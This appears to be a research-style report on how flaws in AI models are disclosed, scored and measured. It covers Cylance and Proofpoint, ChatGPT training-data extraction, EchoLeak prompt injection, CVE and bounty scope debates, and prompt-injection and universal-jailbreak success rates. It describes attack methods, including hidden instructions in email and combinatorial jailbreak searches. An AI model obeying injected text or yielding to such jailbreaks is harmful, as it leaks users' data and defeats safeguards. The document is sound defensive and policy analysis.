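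Proofpoint argued that the copied engine detected only spam, not viruses, and that the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine. The newer engine adjusted its scores for each recipient in real time, so nobody could copy it from a batch of collected scores. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. These are good reasons to think the 9.1 rating was too high, although they come from the company with the most to gain from a lower one. The 3.7 rating is also flawed, because it reflects the leak of some scores but not their use in getting malicious email past the filter. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, lists 3.7 ("low") under CVSS version 3 and 4.3 ("medium") under version 2.

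The analysts also had trouble classifying the flaw. They first filed it under a general category for software that fails to check its input, then moved it to "Incorrect Comparison" in 2021. Neither category describes a copied model. The website that hosts the copied history also lists several attack patterns as relevant, including SQL injection and buffer overflow, which are attacks on ordinary software and unrelated to Pearce and Landers's method.

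Proofpoint's advisory does not name a patch. It recommends a setting that stops the filter's scores from leaking in automatic replies to mail sent to non-existent addresses. Customers could also choose to remove the scores from their email headers altogether, which Proofpoint said would not make the product less effective. Proofpoint's flaw had an identifier, unlike Cylance's, which had a patch. The AI Vulnerability Database, a separate catalogue of AI flaws, later listed Cylance's flaw as AVID-2023-V004 and Proofpoint's as AVID-2023-V009.

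### ChatGPT's training data

Four years later, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities followed the software disclosure routine much more closely. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that a simple kind of prompt made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and reproduce passages from its training data. They recovered more than ten thousand examples with $200 worth of queries, and estimated that someone willing to spend more could extract over ten times as many.

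To check that the model was not inventing plausible text, the team compared its output with nine terabytes of text other researchers had gathered from the internet. They counted a match only if at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row were identical. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of ChatGPT's output consisted of such matches. One answer contained a real email address and telephone number.

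Nobody seems to have noticed the problem before, although ChatGPT had about a hundred million weekly users. In the usual tests for memorised text, the model looked about fifty times more private than any earlier one. OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, and this training hid the memorised text without removing it. With the new prompt, ChatGPT output training data 150 times as often as under the older attacks.

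*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's account for general readers, gives the dates. Milad Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on a different paper. On 31 July the team first found that long stretches of the output matched a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, after what they call a standard 90-day period. They also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models they studied.

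The embargo did not keep the technique itself secret. In early August, before OpenAI had received the draft, several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. None of them realised that the output was training data, so the embargo kept only that fact private for 90 days. It was still worth protecting, since an attacker who took the output for nonsense would have had no reason to collect it. The independent discoveries also support Schneier's point that secrecy cannot stop other people from finding a flaw.

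It is less clear what OpenAI repaired. When 404 Media tried the prompt after publication for *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused it. But The Decoder tested a version of the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and its article *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* indicated that the attack still worked there. If so, the repair covered ChatGPT but not access through Azure. CPO Magazine noted that OpenAI had not made a public statement, so outsiders could not tell how far the repair went. The team's account mentions neither a CVE identifier nor a severity score.

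The researchers did not think a patch of this kind would be enough. They distinguish an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability it uses. A website's firewall can block every request containing a dangerous phrase, but the code behind it is still faulty, and an attacker can try a different phrase. Similarly, OpenAI could easily block the researchers' prompt, but the model would still have memorised its training data and could still stop behaving as an assistant. The researchers expected that other prompts, perhaps quite unlike theirs, would exploit the same weaknesses.

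Within about two months, Breitenbach and Wood had found a related way to get training data out of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while at the file-storage company Dropbox, which they describe in *Bye Bye Bye* (2024). They told OpenAI in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the findings and patched the flaws, and Dropbox published the work on 19 March. The first patch may still have blocked the original prompt, but it had left the underlying weakness in place. Breitenbach and Wood also warned that their attacks carried over to models from other developers, whereas Nasr and colleagues had not managed to make theirs work on any other company's commercial model.

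### Part of a production model, and EchoLeak

In March 2024 some of the same researchers published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They had used ordinary paid queries to recover the last layer of two of OpenAI's older models, for less than twenty dollars. They recovered it only "up to symmetries", which means they could not tell the layer's actual numbers from certain mathematically equivalent sets. One layer is not enough to build a working copy of a model, but developers had assumed that outsiders could not recover any part of one. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layer, then checked their results with the company and deleted the data. They also warned the other services they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder.

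The finders and vendors cooperated far more than in the Proofpoint finding, which was also a kind of model extraction. The remedy was similar because in both cases the interface revealed more information than it needed to. But OpenAI and Google made the change for all their customers, whereas Proofpoint left it to each customer's settings.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the assistant might read the email, follow the instructions, and pass confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

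Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed the service on its own servers. The five-month embargo was long compared with CERT/CC's 45 days or the 90 days that OpenAI got. Microsoft gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, and a critical severity score of 9.3. Such identifiers traditionally help customers work out what to patch. Here customers had nothing to install, but they still got a public record that the flaw had existed and that Microsoft considered it serious, which ChatGPT's users did not get in 2023.

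### The cases side by side

| System and flaw | When the vendor learned of it | Time kept private | What changed | Identifier | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector: evasion | 18 July 2019, on publication | None | File reader, model and the features it uses | CERT/CC note VU#489481, no CVE | Blank at CERT/CC, 7.6 at Positive Technologies |
| Proofpoint spam filter: model extraction | No known private report; public in September 2019 | None known | Advice on customers' settings | CVE-2019-20634 | 9.1 at first, then 3.7 |
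| ChatGPT: leak of training data | 30 August 2023 | 90 days | ChatGPT refused the prompt; other changes unclear | None known | None known |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: related leak | January 2024 | About two months | OpenAI patched the reported attacks | None known | None known |
| OpenAI and Google models: extraction of one layer | Before publication in March 2024 | Until both had changed their interfaces | Limits on the interface | None known | None known |
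| Microsoft 365 Copilot: prompt injection (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | About five months | Repair on Microsoft's servers | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 |

### Which flaws fitted the software process

EchoLeak fitted the software process well because a single company ran the product, the harm was a leak of its customers' data, and engineers could close the path the data took. CVE-2023-29374, an older flaw, is similar. It lets an attacker run code of their choice through a language model, which security staff would call a vulnerability whichever component the attacker used. When Cattell and colleagues looked for CVE entries about machine-learning systems in 2024, they named only this one and Proofpoint's.

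Flaws in what a model had learned fitted the disclosure process for software less well. Cylance's flaw had no CVE identifier, and the two leaks of OpenAI's training data apparently had neither an identifier nor a score. No one published evidence that the underlying weakness was gone in any of the three cases. When the treasurer reported the bug in Tidebook, she could try the patch and see that the stranger's booking no longer appeared. A finder who tries an old prompt on a patched model and gets a refusal learns only that this prompt no longer works through that route. The refusal is weak evidence of a repair, because ChatGPT had looked safe in the standard tests before Nasr and colleagues attacked it.

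However, several cases do not follow this pattern. Proofpoint's flaw came from a model's learned scores and still received an identifier. ChatGPT's leak of personal details would clearly be a vulnerability in ordinary software, but it apparently received none. Spring and colleagues mention another exception, CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID. Apple gave the flaw an identifier and said it had fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". It released no details, so it is impossible to say how thorough the repair was.

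The kind of flaw therefore explains only part of the difference, and the attitudes of the finder and the vendor probably explain much of the rest. The 2020 CVE rules, as quoted by Spring and colleagues, require everyone in the programme to treat something as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. BlackBerry called the Cylance bypass a vulnerability, so it would have qualified under this rule. But the finders did not regard it as one, BlackBerry repaired it in three days, and nobody seems to have pressed for a CVE number. Apple and Microsoft, by contrast, had long experience of publishing numbered vulnerabilities in their own products.

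Six cases are too few to support much more than this, and they are not a representative sample. They are known because the finders wanted to publish them. If a developer fixed a flaw after a private report and neither side disclosed it, it would not appear in this list.

### What has changed since

The way finders disclosed flaws changed most between 2019 and 2023. Skylight Cyber gave no warning, whereas Nasr and colleagues copied the 90-day period from software security and explained it as normal practice. In 2019, even people who knew the disclosure rules well could doubt that they applied to a model. Skylight was a security firm, and Pearce and Landers were speaking at a hacker conference, so the earlier practice can't be attributed to academics who did not know the rules.

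Vendors also have more practice with disclosure now. Experts at a July 2022 workshop, summarised by Musser and colleagues, thought the CVE system was probably broad enough to cover many flaws in AI systems, but they were still urging organisations to try using it that way. Less than three years later, Microsoft assigned a CVE identifier to a prompt injection in a service it hosted and could fix on its own. In 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks. Practice is still uneven, and Elon Musk's company xAI did not answer a report that researchers sent it in 2025.

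Government testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, are a newer kind of finder. When one finds a universal jailbreak before a model's release, it can report directly to the developer's safeguards team. No users need a warning yet, so the usual reasons for an advisory are weak, and the public may learn of the flaw only if the developer or the tester writes about it. None of the finders in the older cases tested the repaired safeguards, but a government tester can, as CAISI did for Fable 5.

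## Which model flaws should be reportable?

BlackBerry considered Skylight Cyber's bypass of Cylance's malware detector a vulnerability, but Skylight did not. Nobody had settled which model failures belong in the disclosure system. Developers must decide which reports to accept, and the people who run public vulnerability lists must decide which flaws get an identifier. These decisions can differ, as they apparently did for ChatGPT's leak of training data.

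### Three proposals

The narrowest proposal keeps the software definition and counts only security vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends it with a comparison to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form. The database runs them as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed them on. In NVIDIA's view, a model that gives a forbidden answer to a strange prompt is also working as designed, and the application around it should have caught the prompt.

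NVIDIA would give a model a CVE identifier only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It thinks models almost never meet either condition. It makes one exception, for a model whose training data someone has deliberately poisoned, because the bad weights are then a specific file that people can track.

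OpenAI applies a similar limit when it assigns identifiers to flaws in its own products. Its policy as a CVE Numbering Authority (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels.

The database comparison is limited because programmers know how to keep an attacker's commands out of a database query, but nobody knows how to build an application that catches every adversarial prompt. If NVIDIA told Harrow that the fault was in Tidebook rather than the rented model, Harrow would still have no way to remove it.

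*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is a wider proposal that adds jailbreaks with serious consequences. Under it, developers would accept jailbreak reports all year round, for cyberattacks as well as for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry most about universal jailbreaks. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, publicly available techniques. Both have a stake in the matter, since Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

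Cattell and colleagues propose the widest definition of a flaw, which covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, even without an attacker or a security breach. They point out that many of the most important reports about AI concern bias and do not fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. Suppose an auditor certifies a model as unbiased, and someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, and the developer needs a chance to correct the bias.

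### A thought experiment in six stages

In 2020, Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if the CVE system accepted machine-learning flaws. They followed an imaginary entry through six stages of vulnerability management, once for an algorithm and once for a trained model.

The paper's example of an algorithm was gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps. CERT/CC had already published a note, without a CVE identifier, warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify inputs as they choose. For a trained model, the paper used an imaginary CVE entry called "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two popular image-recognition models.

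Discovery, the first stage, would hardly change, except that the academics who had published over 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014 would count as vulnerability finders.

At intake, analysts would have to learn about machine learning and then score the flaw. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which is hard to limit when an algorithm has so many uses. Spring and colleagues tried scoring a flaw in gradient descent. An attacker could work over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without logging in or getting help from a user. The error could also spread to whatever the model controls, such as a car that changes lanes and crashes. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum. They suspected that CVSS was at fault, and expected most trained models to score above 9. Such scores would barely help an analyst choose between fifty entries.

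Analyzing a vulnerability means finding its cause and a countermeasure, and researchers had found neither for these attacks. A security team also needs to know whether it owns the vulnerable component, but companies rarely disclose which algorithms their products use, and some might call the choice a trade secret. A flaw in a trained model is easier to deal with. A team that learned of CVE-tee, which is exploited with a printed shirt, could require everyone on site to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one.

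Coordination would puzzle the researchers who found the problem, because they had known about it for years and had already published it. There was also no list of vendors to notify. Academics usually publish without warning, which would conflict with the embargo at the disclosure stage. Spring and colleagues were almost certain of that conflict but did not predict how it would be resolved.

The last stage, response, is difficult because scanners check a program's version, which does not reveal how the model inside it was trained. Even a team that identified its vulnerable models by hand might have no fix to install. Every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new release would arrive with open CVE entries.

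Spring and colleagues also checked the CVE rules of the time, which seemed to call for a single identifier for gradient descent because nobody knew a secure way to use it. Several CERT/CC analysts disagreed and preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of general types of mistake. They reasoned that nobody owns gradient descent and that attackers cannot reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also have to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which they could not do for gradient descent.

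The experiment ended without a recommendation, but it gives a reason to attach any identifiers to particular models or products. The T-shirt entry led to advice that a security team could follow, while the gradient-descent entry did not.

### Measuring a model against its own description

Cattell and colleagues would leave the CVE list unchanged and create a separate list called Common Flaws and Exposures. Their process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, starts before any flaw is reported. The vendor publishes an extended model card, which describes what the system is for and how well it should work. The "intent" section contains a mission statement and, where possible, numbers. The "scope" section lists known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within the next year.

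One of the paper's examples is a malware detector whose model card states a false-negative rate of 10% for any customer with over 100 devices, meaning that it misses one malicious file in ten. If a customer with 200 devices finds that it has missed 300 of the last 1,000 malicious files, that is a flaw, even if no attacker was involved. A single missed file is not a flaw, because the card allows for some misses. Users and developers can therefore compare the observed rate with the stated one instead of arguing about whether a mistake is acceptable.

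The reporter submits samples of the behaviour and explains how they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples show what the reporter claims, then whether the behaviour is outside the card. It may also reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the reporter sent only the worst cases. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential vendor data that the reporter is not allowed to see. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions of the model to check whether the flaw has returned.

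All this depends on what the vendor wrote in the model card. The French company Mistral has a base model meant for other developers to adapt and build into their own systems, and Cattell and colleagues call its card "quite sparse and incomplete" for their purposes. Suppose someone reports that this model readily explains how to make a poison. Mistral could reply that it never promised the model would refuse, so the behaviour is within scope. The reporter could answer that the behaviour is unexpected because Mistral never listed poisons as a known problem. The definition supports both readings, and the card contains nothing that would help the panel decide between them.

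Cattell and colleagues offer a partial answer with a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes into scope whether or not the vendor intended it. But the clause leaves the threshold unspecified, as "X% of users or Y number of deployments", and nobody can easily count the uses of a model that people run on their own machines. The panel could also recommend publicly disclosing a harmful behaviour that is out of scope, which would at least warn the public.

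Vendors also have an incentive to write vague model cards, because a detailed card exposes them to more valid reports. Cattell and colleagues would require a complete card, but they cannot enforce this, and they acknowledge that model cards have no common standard. They planned to test the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of the framework's designers admits that their paper did not discuss the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested it. The process seems most promising for narrow products such as malware detectors and least promising for general-purpose models, which cause most of the present disputes.

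### Google's exclusion and OpenAI's conditions

Google pays for reports of security flaws in its AI products, but SecurityWeek reports that its AI bounty programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, in which a model does not behave as its developer intended. Google encourages people to report these problems but thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's explanation that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

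Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report is evidence for this, although it also interrupted harmless work and did not change what the model could do. Google is probably right that removing the underlying weakness takes years, but that is a poor reason to turn away reports, because a developer can use them to reduce the danger in the meantime.

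Google's reason applies better to the narrower question of which flaws should earn a bounty. Developers usually design bounties for problems that can be confirmed, fixed and closed, and a jailbreak may never be closed. For jailbreaks, Google instead directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, so the exclusion leaves someone who finds a serious jailbreak with few ways to report it. They report that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

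OpenAI tried a compromise in 2026 with its Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. The flaw must be able to cause material harm. For an attack in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent, the behaviour must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Flaws outside the listed categories may qualify case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. A jailbreak that only makes the model swear is out of scope.

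OpenAI's remediation condition is a milder version of Google's reason. OpenAI accepts some unlisted flaws, but only those with a definite repair. The 50% threshold means its analysts don't have to investigate behaviour they cannot reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If a hidden instruction on a web page hijacks one assistant in twenty, and a thousand assistants read the page, the attacker can expect to control about fifty.

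OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks through separate bounties, which researchers must apply to join and keep confidential. In its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for one universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI therefore uses the narrow scope for CVE identifiers and a scope close to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's for its bounties, which are limited to approved researchers and selected models.

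### The current CVE rules

The CVE Program's current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. They have no separate section on AI, but under rule 4.2.3, numbering authorities "MUST NOT" decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rule's examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. An authority therefore cannot accept or refuse a flaw solely because it is in a model.

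The general definition of a vulnerability still applies to AI models: a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. Behaviour with no security impact, which includes most bias, should not count as a vulnerability.

Rule 4.1.6 is the most relevant to jailbreaks, although it does not mention them. It advises authorities not to count the bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A classifier that screens prompts seems clearly to be imperfect detection, so an ordinary jailbreak would probably not qualify. A universal jailbreak might qualify if it showed that the safeguard was fundamentally ineffective. Cylance's detector is harder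 to classify because rule 4.1.6 counts against an identifier, but rule 4.1.1 advises authorities to agree when a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, as BlackBerry did.

Some of the other rules favour assignment. An authority should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so one of the CERT/CC analysts' objections does not hold under the rules. It should also assign one if the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk. When an authority cannot decide, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue under one name. If a consensus then develops, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules.

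OpenAI's policy only partly fits these rules. OpenAI generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. But the rules also recommend an identifier for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, and Microsoft assigned one to EchoLeak even though Microsoft had fixed the service itself. OpenAI's decision may also not be final. If a vulnerability is already public and the responsible authority declines to assign an identifier or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether it qualifies.

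The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from before the 2025 VulnCon conference record that an AI working group was drafting more specific advice on when AI-related vulnerabilities should get identifiers. At a later meeting, board members discussed whether to publish guidance as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. CERT/CC colleagues of Spring et al. had disagreed about this distinction.

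### Whether the CVE Program could cope

The CVE programme published 48,171 identifiers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In February 2026, the incident-response association FIRST forecast about 50,000 for the year. SC Media cites a later forecast of 96,000, about double the 2025 total.

Spring and colleagues estimated that vulnerable models would add no more than several hundred entries a year, less than 1% of that forecast. But they made the estimate before chat assistants existed and did not count jailbreaks. If every universal jailbreak received its own number, a single model could account for hundreds of entries. The total would depend on whether authorities numbered each prompt or the weakness that many prompts share.

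The work each report takes may matter more than the number of reports. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that the authorities of last resort, which assign identifiers when nobody else is responsible, often have to decide with incomplete technical information and wait on overloaded suppliers. Assessing a jailbreak would also require repeated trials of the same prompt, and perhaps a biologist to judge whether the answer is dangerous.

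Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher, told the same forum that people should not panic about the growing count, because CVE exists to give vulnerabilities names and only a small fraction need urgent action. If he is right, a model flaw should be reportable when several parties need a common name for it. Examples include poisoned weights that thousands of companies have downloaded and a jailbreak that works on four developers' models. A common name is less necessary for a weak jailbreak of a single hosted service, because only the service's developer can block it.

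AI companies could take on some of this work. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability coordination, said in April that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. However, the programme is mainly seeking their help with ordinary software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which AI companies can assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models find in other people's products. The companies must supply reproducible evidence and have a human check each finding. If the product's supplier is a numbering authority, they must leave the assignment to the supplier. Otherwise, they can assign an identifier after 72 hours if no other authority has. The pilot does not create a route for flaws in the companies' own models.

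### Four flaws under the three scopes

Only the first of the four examples in the table is real. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it as CVE-2024-3303. The flaw let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) from GitLab, a software-development platform.

| Flaw | Security vulnerabilities only | Vulnerabilities and serious jailbreaks | Anything outside the model card |
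|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection reveals a private issue in GitLab | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the card excludes it |
| A universal jailbreak gets weapons advice from a hosted chat model | No | Yes | Yes, if the card promises refusals |
| Tidebook's assistant tells people with foreign surnames more often that the hall is full | No | Probably not | Yes, if the card promises equal treatment |
| A base model with a vague card gives weapons advice to anyone who asks | No | Unclear, as there is no safeguard to bypass | Probably not |

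The GitLab flaw is easy to classify because the application exposed data it should have protected, and customers could install a new version. The universal jailbreak is the main reason to reject the narrow scope for reports to developers, since a developer can't block a jailbreak it refuses to hear about. The same jailbreak is a weaker reason to give every jailbreak a CVE identifier, because Harrow and its customers might not be able to act on the identifier.

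The surname example needs the widest scope and different evidence. A few hundred requests that are identical except for the surname might prove the flaw, but one treasurer's failure to get a booking does not. Harrow would want to know about the flaw even if no security team considered it their job.

The base model shows that even the widest scope excludes some flaws the others might include. It could give the same advice as the jailbroken chat model, with less effort from the user, but its developer never promised that it would refuse. A scope based on promises therefore excludes it, and it is hard to describe under a scope based on jailbreaks. To include it, a standard would have to judge a model by the harm it makes possible, regardless of what its developer wrote on the model card.

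## How can exploitability be measured?

Once someone accepts a report of a model flaw, they need to assess its exploitability, meaning how little access, skill, time and money an attacker needs to find the flaw and use it reliably. Exploitability does not include the resulting harm, which severity scores add. An analyst can often judge the exploitability of a software bug from the code, but for a model, someone has to run the attack many times and count how often it succeeds.

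A standard could require testers to record the access an attacker needs. Anyone could download Cylance's malware detector and study it at leisure, but a person attacking a hosted model has to get past the developer's filters, and a person attempting a prompt injection may control only one web page. Testers could also record how many attempts, how many hours of expert work and how much money the attack takes. They could record how often it succeeds, how many different harmful requests it works on, and whether it transfers to other models.

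Finding an attack can take far more effort than repeating it. It took a research team to discover that a simple prompt made ChatGPT leak training data, but anyone who read about the prompt could paste it in. A standard would need to measure both kinds of effort, because publication shifts the main concern from how hard an attack is to find to how hard it is to repeat.

### One success in many attempts

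Suppose a hidden instruction in an email hijacks Tidebook's assistant in 5% of attempts. The attacker can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 5% and 20 attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

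The security company Gray Swan published prompt-injection test results in December 2026. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised the best model in the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks", and the worst, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety results, describes an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. That version had 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, in which a model did a realistic task while reading text that an attacker had tampered with. It measured the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, so the December figures are probably not the share of attacks that succeed. If they measure the same probability, an attacker with 15 attempts has a 2.3% chance of hijacking Gemini 4 Argon.

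The measured rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Gray Swan took its attacks from a public competition. Competitors had to hijack the model without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). A test that also counted visible hijackings would produce higher rates for the same models.

Solving the formula for p gives a rate per attempt of about 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon, or one in 640, and about 17% for Nemotron, or one in six. The published figures for the two models differ by a factor of about 40, but the rates per attempt differ by a factor of more than 100. The gap is smaller in the published figures because no model can score above 100%, however many of the 15 attacks succeed.

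### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Anthropic's system card lists results for both one attempt and 15, so readers can check this assumption.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Within 15, if attempts were independent | Within 15, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
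| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

In all three cases the formula predicts too many successes, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who fails ten times is likely facing a hard scenario and will keep failing. The rates of 0.16% and 17% are therefore probably too low. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 1.5% per attempt, about half the measured rate.

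Another of Anthropic's tests shows the effect more clearly. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 times out of 2,800. All the successes came from one task, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every task had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about nine of them at the same average rate. Because the average describes none of the 14 tasks well, a standard should also ask for the number of scenarios an attacker broke at least once.

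Attempts also depend on one another because attackers learn from failure. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models for the network company Cisco, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The two methods ranked the models differently. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, single messages succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of cases and against Claude Opus 4.6 in 3.6%. In conversations the rates rose to 24.7% and 16.2%, which made GPT-5.4 the less safe of the two. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Micro succeeded less often in conversations (30.9%) than with single messages (64.9%). A company choosing between these models would need to know which kind of attack it is likely to face.

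The results also depend on which parts of the system the tester includes. When Anthropic tested its models as browser assistants without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Claude Mythos 5 and 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model. In the Gray Swan comparison, Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while other developers' models ran as released to the public, including any filters.

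Developers do not yet report comparable numbers. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic gave success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks on one kind of product, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Gray Swan's test measures how often prompt injections succeed against a model. A test for jailbreaks also has to measure breadth. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) measured both breadth and cost, testing four leading models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

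The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 of them largely at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 against every model.

The full test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of the five domains. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in three stages. A combination had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Only combinations that passed both stages were tested on all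 72. If a combination succeeded on more than three quarters of these, the researchers counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
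| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain, but not necessarily in all five. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations passed this test against Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert chose blocks that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any one model. For Grok and Gemini, the random and expert attacks were strongest in much the same domains, so a developer can use even a cheap random search to find where its safeguards are weak.

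FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports a total of 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. Many share most of their building blocks, so Grok has fewer than 448 separate weaknesses, and a developer might block dozens of the jailbreaks with one change.

### What the $58 pays for

The researchers calculated the average cost by dividing what they spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. For Grok 4.5, this implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total. The figure leaves out the work of building the toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have already. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, therefore describes the amounts as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

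The same summary says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". This claim is stronger than the paper's results, in which neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

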